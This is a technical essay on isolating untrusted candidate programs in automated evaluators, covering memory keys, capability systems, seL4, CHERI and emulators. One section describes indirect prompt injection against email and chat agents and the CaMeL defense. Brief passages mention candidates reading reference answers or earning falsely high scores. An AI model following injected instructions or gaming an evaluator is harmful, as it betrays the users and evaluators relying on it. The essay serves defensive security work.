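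A candidate also has to exist in WebAssembly form. For Python, that means compiling the interpreter and any extension libraries. shayon.dev's guide originally described this as impractical for arbitrary code, but included a correction a few days later. According to the correction, Python's developers now support a WebAssembly version, and a separate project, Pyodide, includes common scientific libraries such as NumPy.

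### Sixteen keys and one register

Memory protection keys move the check into the processor. On x86 machines, each page table entry has four spare bits for a key, so every page of memory carries one of 16 keys. A 32-bit register holds two bits for each key, which the Linux kernel's *Memory Protection Keys* documentation calls Access Disable and Write Disable. For key k, these are bits 2k and 2k + 1 respectively, counting from zero. The processor checks the register on every read and write, in addition to the ordinary page permissions.

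Take a version of the matrix routine that runs on the main processor, since these keys do not cover a GPU's own memory. The evaluator assigns keys as follows and sets the register before it calls the candidate:

| Key | Pages | Candidate's rights | Bit set | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Candidate's working memory | Read and write | None | 0x00 |
| 1 | Reference answers | None | 2 | 0x04 |
| 2 | Candidate's output | Read and write | None | 0x00 |
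| 3 | Shared input | Read only | 7 | 0x80 |

Bit 2 is worth 4 and bit 7 is worth 128, so the register holds 132, or 0x84 in hexadecimal. If the candidate reads a reference answer or writes to the input, the processor raises a fault. When the candidate returns, the evaluator sets the register to zero so that it can compare the output with the answers.

A set bit denies access, so a zero leaves a key open. A real evaluator would also put its timing and comparison data behind key 1 and close any key it was not using.

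Each processor core has its own copy of the register, and the kernel saves and restores it for each thread, so two threads in one process can have different rights at the same time. Changing those rights takes one instruction and doesn't modify the page tables. Keys apply to whole pages, so two objects on the same four-kilobyte page always share a key. On x86, keys block reads and writes but not execution. Arm's version also controls execution, but has only eight keys.

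### ERIM's gates and code inspection

Switching is fast because the instruction that changes the register works in user mode, but a candidate could execute the same instruction and open every domain. Keys alone therefore protect the evaluator from accidents, such as a stray write, but not from a program that changes the register.

ERIM makes keys usable against hostile code. It divides a process into a trusted component and an untrusted one, and allows the register to change only inside short sequences called call gates:

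1. The gate sets the register to a value that opens the trusted component's memory.
2. The very next step enters the trusted component at an entry point fixed in advance.
3. When the trusted component has finished, the gate sets the register to the value that closes its memory.
4. The gate checks that the register really holds the closing value. If it doesn't, the gate ends the program.

The last check guards against the untrusted component jumping into the middle of the gate. ERIM also inspects every page of code before it can run, and accepts an instruction that changes the register only if one of these safeguards immediately follows it. The untrusted component may otherwise contain any machine code, so ERIM suits candidates that arrive as compiled programs.

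Inspection is hard because x86 instructions vary in length, so the bytes of a forbidden instruction can appear by accident inside a longer instruction or across two adjacent ones. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues searched all 204,370 binaries in five Linux distributions and found 1,213 occurrences of the two instructions that can change the register. A standard tool could decode 1,023 of these, and ERIM's rewriter replaced each one with equivalent code. The researchers couldn't test the rewritten programs on real inputs because they didn't know which inputs would reach the changed code. Instead, they ran similar sequences in two programs built for the purpose.

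Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues isolated the encryption keys for individual sessions in the web server NGINX, which uses them more than a million times a second at full load. Throughput fell by less than 5% when the server repeatedly sent the same small file, and by 2.7% when it served a more realistic set of Wikipedia pages. Isolation through kernel-managed page tables had an overhead of up to 65% in the same kind of test. In another experiment, they isolated a JavaScript runtime from the database library SQLite. The average overhead was 4.3%, but it exceeded 15% in one test that switched between domains 8 million times a second.

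ERIM's trusted computing base includes the processor, the kernel and the trusted component, which must itself contain no exploitable bugs. Its threat model leaves out side channels.

### Browser engines and Cloudflare Workers

Production systems mostly use keys as a second barrier behind a compiler or language runtime. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, compiles scripts while they run. The compiling thread has to write machine code, and the thread that runs the script should only execute it, so V8 uses keys to give each thread only the rights it needs.

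Cloudflare's Workers service runs customers' scripts in V8 on shared servers. Each script has its own isolate, a separate instance of the engine, and one process holds many isolates. In September 2025, Corry and Gupta described in *Safe in the sandbox* how Cloudflare had added keys to separate the isolates. Each isolate received one of about 12 available keys at random. If a script used a bug in V8 to try to read another isolate's memory, the two isolates would have different keys in about 92% of cases, and the processor would then stop the read.

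A careful layout improves on those odds for one common kind of bug. V8 stores positions in a script's memory as 32-bit offsets, as WebAssembly does, but a corrupted array could still reach up to 32 gigabytes outside the sandbox. Unmapped guard regions of that size would use up the address space, so Cloudflare instead packs the sandboxes side by side and assigns keys in rotation, ensuring that no two sandboxes within 32 gigabytes of each other share a key. Each sandbox then serves as a guard region for its neighbors, and an out-of-bounds access from a corrupted array always traps.

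WebAssembly runtimes have the same shortage of addresses. A process on an ordinary x86 machine has 2⁴⁷ bytes of address space, enough for 16,384 sandboxes of 8 gigabytes each. ColorGuard, the other technique in the paper by Narayan and colleagues, places small linear memories in space previously reserved for guard regions and gives nearby ones different keys, so a process can hold up to 15 times as many sandboxes. In simulated cloud workloads, this raised throughput by up to 29% compared with spreading the sandboxes over several processes. Wasmtime includes an implementation.

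These layouts work only if the compiler and the runtime agree exactly on where everything is. ColorGuard's code had passed human review and automated testing, but when its developers tried to prove it correct, they found one bug and several missing safety checks. A 2026 flaw in Wasmtime had a related cause. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-34987* page, a compiler that Wasmtime does not use by default assumed that part of a register was empty when it might not be. A program could then reach memory outside its own region, whatever the size of the guard regions.

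Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (2026) describes a service that loads code written by an AI agent into a new isolate, passes it only the interfaces it needs and can block all internet access. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds, which Cloudflare says is about 100 times faster than a container, and uses a few megabytes of memory. An operator can therefore create one for a single snippet and then discard it.

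Corry and Gupta explicitly assume that an attacker may be able to corrupt data inside the sandbox but cannot run arbitrary machine code, which could switch the keys off. A script in JavaScript or WebAssembly meets this condition as long as the compiler works correctly, since neither language has an instruction for changing the register that controls the keys. A candidate written in C++ and compiled elsewhere does not meet it, so it needs the kind of inspection ERIM performs.

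### The kernel's view of the process

Even if inspection is perfect, a candidate that can't reach a page itself may be able to get the kernel to act on it. The kernel checks what a process may do, but the domains divide memory within a process, and many kernel services ignore them. The kernel then becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights for a caller that lacks them. *PKU Pitfalls* (Connor, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) showed that two then-recent isolation systems based on keys, also called PKU, were vulnerable to this.

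Linux does apply the keys in ordinary cases. If a program asks the kernel to read a file into a closed page, the request fails, as a direct write would. But the Linux kernel documentation warns that the kernel's background threads use a default register value instead of the program's.

The obvious remedy is to filter system calls according to which domain makes them, as Wahbe and colleagues did in 1993. Connor and colleagues extended an existing filter to stop their attacks, but found the overhead high because the filter passed calls through a separate supervising process. *Jenny* (Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues, 2022) uses separate rules for each domain and reports an overhead of 0% to 5% on NGINX. This suggests that the high overhead came from how the calls were intercepted rather than from filtering itself.

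It is harder to know when the rules are complete. *You shall not (by)pass!* examined later designs that combined safe call gates with a filter and were supposed to need no other defense. It demonstrated two attacks on a leading example and proposed a new framework in response. Each repair had covered the routes known at the time, but the kernel offers many services that can affect memory indirectly.

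Hardware could close the first gap by letting only the kernel change the register. Older Arm processors had memory domains that worked this way, but every switch required a system call, which removed much of the speed advantage. Arm's newer keys let user programs change the register, which reopens the gap. *Limitations and Opportunities of Modern Hardware Isolation Mechanisms* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares protection keys with other recent features, including memory tagging and Arm's Morello processor, which implements the capability design CHERI, and describes all of them as still at an early stage. None of the memory schemes reliably prevents leaks through speculative execution, in which a processor starts instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Cloudflare nevertheless added in-process isolation partly to reduce that risk.

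### Sandlock and the ordinary process

If the kernel distinguishes only between processes, one option is to run each candidate in its own process and reduce the overhead of confining it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) does this for commands that AI agents run on a programmer's own computer. It needs no virtual machine, container image or administrator rights. It uses features already in Linux, so the sandbox boundary matches one that the kernel enforces.

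Sandlock sorts its rules by when it can decide them. The folders a candidate may read or write are known before it starts, so Sandlock passes those rules to Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files and network ports. A system-call filter blocks other dangerous requests. Some decisions depend on what the candidate does while it runs, such as which server it contacts. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process.

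If Sandlock's supervisor approved an address and then let the candidate's call continue, another thread could change the address in between. The supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself.

A command started in Sandlock takes about 5 milliseconds longer than one with no sandbox. Docker took about 44 times as long from start to finish on the same laptop-class machine. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise. Supervision slowed a short network exchange from 20 microseconds to 55, which hardly matters when an agent is waiting for a reply from a language model.

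Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and exceeding a memory limit, and Sandlock enforced its rules in all ten. None of the checks tried to break out of the sandbox. Sandlock relies on the whole host kernel being secure, as a container does, and its memory limit counts requested addresses and can miss some growth. For hostile programs from many customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM.

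Because starting a process this way has so little overhead, an agent's task can run as a chain of separately confined stages. For example, one stage may read private data without network access, while the next may use the network but cannot open the data. Sandlock enforces those limits on each stage but does not inspect the data passed between them, so a compromised stage can still use that data to influence the next one.

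## The case for giving programs only capabilities

Virtual machines and memory domains control which memory a candidate can reach, but not what it may do with the things it can reach. A coding agent in a microVM, for example, can still delete its user's shared files because it runs with the user's rights. Rights that a program can use merely because of who runs it are called ambient authority.

Supporters of capabilities want to eliminate ambient authority. Since a capability both names a resource and authorizes its use, a program can start with no rights and affect only what other programs give it. An evaluator testing a matrix multiplication routine gives it one capability to read the inputs and another to write the output. The evaluator doesn't need a list of forbidden files, servers and system calls, because the routine has no way to refer to any of them.

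The idea of giving programs only capabilities dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn at MIT were working out how computations belonging to many people could share one machine. They gave each computation a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read it, write to it or execute it. A computation addressed a word of memory by giving the segment's position in its C-list and the word's position in the segment, so it had no way to address a segment that wasn't on its list.

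*Early Capability Architectures*, a history of such machines, lists the operations in this design, three of which are enough to set up a sandbox. One creates an inferior computation, another copies a capability into the inferior's list with chosen access rights, and the third deletes it from that list.

### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story that Norman Hardy published in 1988. Around 1977 he worked with a system at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. The system's compiler was in a directory called SYSX and kept statistics in a file there, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to.

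One user typed the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information with debugging output.

No memory boundary had failed, and the compiler had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the operators and the user and could not keep the two separate.

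He considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write output to any file in SYSX, but somebody might have a good reason to put it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and programmers would have to change the compiler whenever the operators added one. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

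Passing a capability instead of a name removes the problem:

1. When the operators install the compiler, they give it a capability to write to the statistics file and no other rights in SYSX.
2. A user asks for debugging output in a particular file. The user's command program, which has only the user's own capabilities, looks for one that allows writing to that file. If the user has named the billing file, there is none to pass on and the request fails.
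3. If the user may write to the file, the command program passes the capability to the compiler.
4. The compiler writes its debugging output through the user's capability and its statistics through the operators' capability.

The compiler no longer looks up files by name, so it cannot open one using the wrong party's rights. It needs no special rule for the billing file, and any sensitive file the operators add later is protected in the same way.

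Hardy and his colleagues later built KeyKOS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities. They had feared that the capabilities would fill most of the storage, but their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many separate mechanisms.

### Access lists and three supposed myths

Most operating systems attach an access list to each file, recording who may use it and how. It is easy to think that capabilities hold the same information in a different arrangement. Here are the rights in the matrix example:

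| | Reference answers | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Read and write | Read and write | Read |
| Candidate | None | Read | Write |

An access list stores one column of this table, and a C-list stores one row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that it is a myth that the two are therefore equivalent. The table shows which rights each program has at one moment, but not how programs refer to resources or how the rights change.

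With access lists, a program names a file and the system then checks the program's rights, but the name itself carries no authority. This separation between name and authority let a user make the compiler use its own rights on the billing file. With capabilities, a program cannot refer to a resource without also presenting the right to use it.

Access lists also have to name the programs that hold the rights. Processes start and stop too often to be listed individually, so in practice the lists name user accounts. An evaluator that runs a thousand candidates under one account therefore gives them all the same rights. In a capability system, each running program holds its own capabilities, so each candidate can have different rights without needing its own account.

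The second supposed myth is that capabilities spread out of control because any holder can pass them on. Miller and colleagues answer that passing one on requires two capabilities, one for the resource and one for communicating with the recipient. A candidate with no capability for reaching another program can't send that program anything. Transfers can't connect two groups of programs that weren't already connected, so an operator can check confinement by tracing which programs can reach which others.

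The third is that nobody can take a capability back. This is literally true, but the evaluator can give the candidate a capability for a small forwarding object instead of the resource itself. When the evaluator turns off the forwarder, the candidate keeps its capability but can no longer use it to reach the resource. The method works where programs use resources by sending messages, since a forwarder can pass any message along. It is harder to apply to memory, which programs read directly.

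### Capsicum's file descriptors

A capability system built from scratch would need new versions of almost all existing software, but Unix systems already contain something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the program's rights and returns a small number called a file descriptor, which the program uses for all later reads and writes. The kernel keeps the table that maps these numbers to open files, so a program can't forge a useful descriptor, but it can pass one it holds to another program.

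*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) turned these descriptors into proper capabilities on FreeBSD, a free Unix system. Ordinary descriptors allow too much, since even one for reading a file lets a program change some of the file's settings, such as who else may use it. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability with a mask that specifies which of about 60 possible rights it allows. A program can use a capability it already has to make one with fewer rights, but the kernel prevents it from adding any.

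The wrapper would achieve little if the program could open another file by name. Capsicum therefore adds capability mode, which a process enters with a single system call and can never leave. Its child processes inherit the mode. In this mode, the kernel refuses requests that depend on names shared by the whole system, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses.

Suppose a candidate in capability mode has descriptor 4, a capability for the library directory /lib. It makes three requests relative to that descriptor:

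- "libc.so.7" succeeds, because the file is inside /lib.
- "../etc/passwd" fails, because ".." leads up and out of the directory.
- "/etc/passwd" fails, because it starts from the top of the file system.

Capsicum checks rights in the kernel function that converts a descriptor into a file, instead of relying only on a filter in front of the system calls. It changes that function so that all kernel code that calls it must declare which rights the operation needs, and the compiler reports an error if a programmer forgets. This compiler check is better evidence of completeness than a list of known routes, and reliance on such a list was the weakness of the system-call filters for memory domains.

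Applications needed only small changes. Confining tcpdump, a tool that reads network traffic, took about ten lines of code, and confining parts of the Chromium browser took 100. One of Chromium's sandboxes on another operating system needed 22,000. Confining the compression program gzip added a fixed 2.4 milliseconds to its running time. However, a program that expects to open files by name still needs rewriting, and the whole FreeBSD kernel remains in the trusted computing base.

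### seL4's capability tables

seL4 has a far smaller kernel, with a mathematical proof behind it, and uses capabilities for nearly everything. According to Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, a program can make only one system call without a capability, and that call gives up the rest of its turn on the processor. To send a message, stop a thread or arrange memory, it must tell the kernel which capability to use.

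The capabilities themselves stay in tables that the kernel manages. A program sees only the address of a slot in its tables, so altering that number can at most select another of its own slots. Grosvenor and Walker give a layout in which the address 0x00F06000 leads to a capability as follows:

1. The kernel starts with the program's root table. The first hexadecimal digit, 0, must match a prefix attached to that table.
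2. The next two digits, 0F, select slot 15, which contains a capability for a second table.
3. The following digit, 0, must match the second table's prefix.
4. The digits 60 select slot 96, which contains the capability that the program wants. The kernel ignores the last two digits.

If a prefix does not match or the slot is empty, the request fails.

An evaluator can use these tables to share its inputs with a candidate. It starts with a capability for reading and writing the relevant page of memory, has the kernel create a read-only copy of that capability, and places the copy in the candidate's table. If the evaluator requests more rights for a copy than the original has, the kernel silently drops the extra rights.

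The kernel records this in a derivation tree, with the evaluator's original as the parent of the copy. When the test is over, the evaluator revokes the original's descendants, and the kernel deletes them from every program's table. The evaluator keeps its own capability. It does not have to track any further copies the candidate made, because the kernel has already recorded them.

A separate right, called Grant, controls whether a program can attach capabilities to its messages. As a practical answer to the second myth, the evaluator can let the candidate send back results but withhold Grant, so that the candidate cannot use the same channel to pass rights to anyone else.

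Capabilities for unused memory protect availability in a similar way. When a program asks the seL4 kernel for a new thread or table, the program has to supply the memory from its own allotment rather than a common pool. A candidate that creates objects without limit therefore runs out of its own memory without using any of the evaluator's.

### Table lookups and the Intel iAPX 432

seL4 can afford to search a table because it does so only when a program makes a request to the kernel. Ordinary reads and writes go through the processor's page tables. The early capability machines were more ambitious and applied capabilities to memory itself, so they faced a search on every access.

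In the 1966 design, reading word 20 of the segment in entry 3 takes two memory references. The processor first reads entry 3 to find where the segment begins and whether the program may read it, then reads word 20. If the entry refers to another table, it takes more.

Intel's iAPX 432, a processor project begun in 1975, is the usual cautionary example. In a talk reported in *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025), Carl Shaw of the processor company Codasip attributed the chip's poor performance mainly to this indirection. The chip found only niche uses.

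CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, avoids the search by putting the contents of the table entry into the pointer. When a program loads a pointer into a register, the limits and permissions load with it, so the processor already has the information it needs to check each access. The drawback is that CHERI's pointers are larger, with 256 bits in 2015 compared with 64 for an ordinary pointer on such a machine. A later version compresses the limits and needs only 128 bits, but programs with many pointers still use more memory and fill the processor's caches sooner.

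### A CHERI capability for 4,096 bytes

Watson, Woodruff and colleagues (2015), in *CHERI*, describe the 256-bit format. Suppose the evaluator has a capability for 65,536 bytes of memory and wants the candidate to read one block of 4,096 bytes inside it. It derives a second capability from the first:

| Field | Bits | Evaluator's capability | Candidate's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64 | 0x10000 | 0x14000 |
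| Length | 64 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Offset | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissions | 31 | Load and store data | Load data |
| Sealed | 1 | No | No |
| Object type | 24 | Not used | Not used |

The fields take up 248 of the capability's 256 bits, leaving eight spare. A one-bit tag outside those 256 bits marks them as a valid capability. Memory has one tag for every place that can hold a capability, and a program can't access the tags by reading or writing ordinary addresses.

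The candidate can now read the byte at offset 100, because the processor adds the offset to the base, gets 0x14064 and confirms that this address is inside the block. The last permitted offset is 4,095. A read at offset 4,096 would access 0x15000, the first byte beyond the block, so the processor raises an exception. It also raises an exception if the candidate tries to write anywhere in the block, because the capability does not permit stores.

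The derivation succeeded because CHERI's instructions are monotonic, meaning that they can keep or reduce the rights in a capability but not increase them. A new capability has to meet three conditions:

new base ≥ old base

new base + new length ≤ old base + old length

new permissions ⊆ old permissions

The candidate's capability starts at 0x14000, above the evaluator's start at 0x10000, and ends at 0x15000, below the evaluator's end at 0x20000. It permits loading, which the evaluator's capability also permits.

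If the candidate tries to double the length to 8,192 bytes, the new end would be 0x16000. That is beyond the old end of 0x15000, so the second condition fails and the processor raises an exception. The candidate has to start from a capability it holds, so it makes no difference that 0x16000 lies within the evaluator's larger region. If the candidate tries to add permission to store, the third condition fails.

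The candidate also can't forge a capability by writing its 256 bits into memory as ordinary data, because an ordinary write clears the tag. The result contains a plausible base and length, but the processor treats it as a number and doesn't allow its use as a capability.

Monotonicity also limits what the candidate can gain access to over time. It can reach the memory described by the capabilities in its registers, the memory described by any capabilities stored there, and so on. Loading data and loading capabilities are separate permissions, so the evaluator can withhold the second to prevent the candidate from loading a capability left among the inputs.

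This protection depends on which capabilities the candidate program starts with. CHERI is a hybrid design, so older programs with ordinary pointers still run, and the processor checks their accesses against a default capability. In the 2015 system, a new process received a default capability that covered its entire address space. Code that needs to be confined must start with a much narrower one, or it has ambient authority over everything in the process.

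Unlike memory protection keys, CHERI has no small fixed limit on the number of memory regions, can protect a single byte, and gives the candidate no instruction for restoring rights it has lost. Watson, Woodruff and colleagues designed it to keep a compartment contained even after an attacker had introduced new machine code into it.

Their threat model was still one of honest programmers whose mistakes let hostile data take control. They thought modest changes to the program loader would also protect against code that was hostile from the start. It is safer to assume that a candidate program is hostile in this way. The protection does not cover side channels in the processor.

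### Sealed capabilities and calls between compartments

The candidate sometimes has to call a service in the evaluator, for example to report progress. Giving it an ordinary capability for the service's code and data would expose the evaluator's private state. CHERI solves this by sealing the capability. A program can hold a sealed capability, pass it on, or use it to request a call to the service, but cannot change it, read through it or jump to it.

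A service has two sealed capabilities, one for its code and one for its data, and both carry the same 24-bit object type. A call proceeds in this order:

1. The candidate presents the pair. The system checks that both are valid and sealed, that their types match, and that only the code capability permits execution. A candidate therefore can't combine one service's code with another's data.
2. The kernel saves the caller's place on a trusted stack that neither side can reach.
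3. The kernel unseals the pair for the service and clears every register that does not hold an argument, so that the candidate leaves no data or rights behind by accident.
4. The service runs on its own data and the arguments. When it returns, the kernel restores the candidate's place and clears the unused registers again.

The kernel also does not pass capabilities marked as local, such as those for a program's temporary working memory, because the service might keep one after the caller had reused the memory for something else.

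System calls needed a similar restriction because, with memory domains, the kernel carried out requests from any code in the process. In the version of FreeBSD adapted for CHERI, code can make system calls only if its code capability includes a special permission. Confined code lacks this permission and accesses files through sealed objects instead. Each object contains one file descriptor, which the caller can't replace.

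An empty call into a compartment and back took 632 processor cycles, compared with 12 for an ordinary function call. The same exchange between two processes took about 33,000 cycles with shared memory and 41,000 through a pipe. These measurements come from a prototype on a reconfigurable chip running at 100 megahertz, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times. Extra hardware for clearing registers and checking arguments would have cut the 632 cycles to about 475. The team later called its original goal of a one-cycle switch naive.

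Capabilities also slowed the code inside a compartment. Earlier measurements found an overhead of 5% to 20% in common cases and 50% to 70% in programs that mostly move pointers. Codasip reports less than 5% for one of its recent processors.

The most useful test of the security benefit was tcpdump, which needs high privileges and has a long history of flaws in its packet-parsing code. Watson, Woodruff and colleagues analyzed 29 flaws published from 1999 to 2015. Tcpdump's existing Capsicum sandbox kept an attacker from taking over the machine, but the attacker could still control all of tcpdump and hide later traffic from the operator. Dividing the program into CHERI compartments mitigated all but two of the flaws, usually by letting tcpdump restart one compartment and continue.

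The additions amounted to just over 1% of tcpdump's code. The other two flaws depended on rights that someone would have had to grant the compartment, so the team classed them as policy problems. An evaluator faces the same limit, because no mechanism can determine which rights are safe to grant.

### CaMeL's plans and tagged data

An AI agent that reads email on a user's behalf resembles Hardy's compiler. It acts with the user's rights, but it also reads text from strangers, which may contain instructions. Hiding instructions in material that a model will process is called indirect prompt injection. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that gVisor or a microVM does not help if the agent has permission to send email, because emailing private data to a stranger is a permitted use of the service.

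CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies ideas from capability systems to this problem. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
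2. An interpreter runs the plan and fetches the messages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns Bob's address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

A hostile message in the channel can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step that forwards the user's files, because the model that writes the steps never reads the message. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would prevent sending to the wrong address, but it would also prevent sending to the right one, since both addresses come from the same channel. According to Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard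 test of such attacks, and many of its failures came from treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, but they differ from those in seL4 or CHERI. A CaMeL tag records where a value came from, and a separate policy determines whether a tool may be used, so holding a tagged value does not itself grant that right. The quarantined model is closer to the classical idea, because it starts with no tools and can affect only the value it returns.

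*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. These tests ran with the policies switched off, so the improvement came entirely from separating the plan from the data. The paper also showed that the guarantee for a single agent does not automatically extend to a group, because one agent's untrusted data can reach the next as an instruction.

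CaMeL checks each call only just before it runs, so a long plan may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of possible states and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that disconnects a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it returns the path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT is deliberately cautious about loops and may reject some safe plans.

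### Component interfaces in WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a practical way to apply the same discipline to candidates that are ordinary programs, because a program can call only the outside functions that its host links to it. The component model, a newer layer of the standard, lets developers describe those functions in a typed interface that lists everything a component needs and provides.

The matrix routine could be a component that needs nothing from outside and provides one function, which takes two lists of numbers and returns a third. The runtime copies the lists in and out, so the candidate and the evaluator share no memory. The candidate has no access to a file system, network or clock, which anyone can confirm by reading a few lines of the interface instead of the candidate's code.

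A candidate component that needs a file receives a handle for it. As in seL4, the handle is only a number, which the runtime looks up in a table it keeps for that component. The host can also lend a handle for a single call. If the component still holds the handle when the call returns, the runtime stops the component with a trap.

The types also guard against unexpected kinds of data, which had given some of AlphaEvolve's candidates falsely high scores. If the interface requires a list of numbers, a program can't supply a piece of text or a custom object instead. But the list can still have the wrong length or contain the special value "not a number", so the evaluator has to check for those.

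## The case for a small emulator and a proof

A WebAssembly component with no access to outside functions still runs as compiled instructions directly on the processor, so a compiler bug can let it reach the evaluator's memory. An emulator instead reads the candidate's instructions one at a time, as data, and carries out each one in software. If none of the emulated machine's instructions refers to anything outside that machine, the candidate cannot express an attack on the evaluator. If the emulator is also small enough, its designers can prove that it works as intended.

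### A machine with 65,536 bytes

An emulator written in C might use an array M of 65,536 bytes, numbered from 0 to 65,535, as its memory. It would also have eight 16-bit registers and a 16-bit program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. The evaluator copies the candidate and its inputs into M, starts the emulator, and reads the output from an agreed place in M when the candidate halts. The reference answers are elsewhere in the evaluator's memory.

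A 16-bit number has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, one for each byte of the array. To show that no store can land anywhere else, it is enough to check each kind of instruction that writes:

| What the candidate does | Example | Where the write lands |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a byte at the address in a register | The register holds 65,535 | M[65,535], the last byte |
| Stores a byte at a register plus an offset | 65,000 + 1,000 = 66,000 | M[464], since 66,000 − 65,536 = 464 |
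| Stores two bytes | The address is 65,535 | M[65,535] and M[0] |
| Pushes a byte onto the stack | The stack pointer moves down from 0 | M[65,535] |
| Changes a register | Three bits of the instruction select it | One of the eight registers |

A carelessly written emulator would fail on the cases in the second and third rows. C normally does the addition with more than 16 bits, so the programmer has to cut the sum back to 16 bits before using it as an index. A two-byte store at the last address would run one byte past the end of memory if the emulator wrote both bytes at once, so it has to calculate the address of each byte and write it separately.

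Jumps change only the program counter, and an unknown instruction stops the machine. So every step can change only the array, the registers and the program counter. Since this holds for one step from any starting state, it holds for any number of steps. The proof doesn't depend on what the candidate program contains, so it still holds if the candidate overwrites its own instructions, because the emulator interprets the new ones by the same rules.

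The same reasoning applies to loads, so the candidate can't copy the reference answers. The emulator can also count instructions and stop after a fixed number, which protects availability.

This proof is about a C program, so it depends on the hardware and software beneath it. The compiler has to translate the C faithfully. The processor has to behave as its manual describes, and neither the kernel nor any device may write to the emulator's memory. The memory chips have to keep the values stored in them. The proof also doesn't cover how long each instruction takes, so it doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

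### Tierra's programs and their parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray relied on an informal version of this argument in 1990, when he wanted to watch programs copy themselves, mutate and evolve. Levy (1992) reports in *Artificial life* that Ray first planned to run them as real machine code on an isolated computer labeled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. Researchers at Los Alamos suggested that he instead invent an imaginary computer whose machine language would not work anywhere else.

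Ray's imaginary computer, Tierra, had 32 instructions and usually 60,000 bytes of memory. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that its programs were "nothing more than data on a real computer" and no more dangerous than a word processor's text file. Only the program that owned a block of memory could write to it, but any program could read or execute another's code.

The first program had 80 instructions. A mutation in one particular bit made it measure its own length as 45, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. They could still reproduce by running a neighbor's. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed.

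Tierra's write protection worked, and the parasites stayed inside the system. But a proof that programs can't leave an emulator doesn't show that they are isolated from one another inside it, so an evaluator should give each candidate program its own array.

Tierra was also slow. Ray's laptop executed about 12 million emulated instructions an hour, or 3,300 a second, on a processor running at 20 million cycles a second. That is roughly 6,000 cycles per instruction, although some of those cycles were used to manage the population.

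### Noninterference

A proof that a candidate has no effect outside its sandbox needs an exact definition of "no effect". Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave one, called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They describe a system as a state machine with users, which can be programs, that issue commands.

Let w be any sequence of commands, each labeled with the user who issued it. Let run(w) be the state that the machine reaches after those commands, and let out(s, u) be everything that user u can see in state s. Finally, let purge<sub>G</sub>(w) be the same sequence with every command from the group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

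out(run(w), u) = out(run(purge<sub>G</sub>(w)), u).

In words, the users in H see exactly what they would have seen if the users in G had done nothing at all.

Suppose the evaluator stores the reference answer 42, the candidate writes 7 to its own memory, and the evaluator reads the reference answer. The evaluator still reads 42 if the candidate's command is deleted. If deleting the candidate's commands never changes what the evaluator reads, in any possible sequence, then the candidate can't affect the evaluator, which is integrity. Confidentiality is the same property with the roles exchanged, so that deleting the evaluator's commands, including the one that stores the answer, never changes what the candidate sees.

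Complete noninterference would make the candidate useless, since the evaluator has to read its output. A designer can solve this by treating the evaluator as two users, one that reads the output and another that holds the reference answers and the clock. The candidate may then interfere only with the first.

The definition covers only what the function *out* records. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users might also get information in ways outside the system, but did not try to describe those ways.

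### What seL4's proofs cover

Programs on seL4 run directly on the processor, not in an emulator, but the kernel's developers used the same kind of argument as for the 65,536-byte machine. They showed that everything the kernel can do preserves certain rules.

Kit, the earliest kernel with such a proof, had only about 300 lines of machine code for an imaginary computer, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, and verifying it took about 22 person-years, according to the survey.

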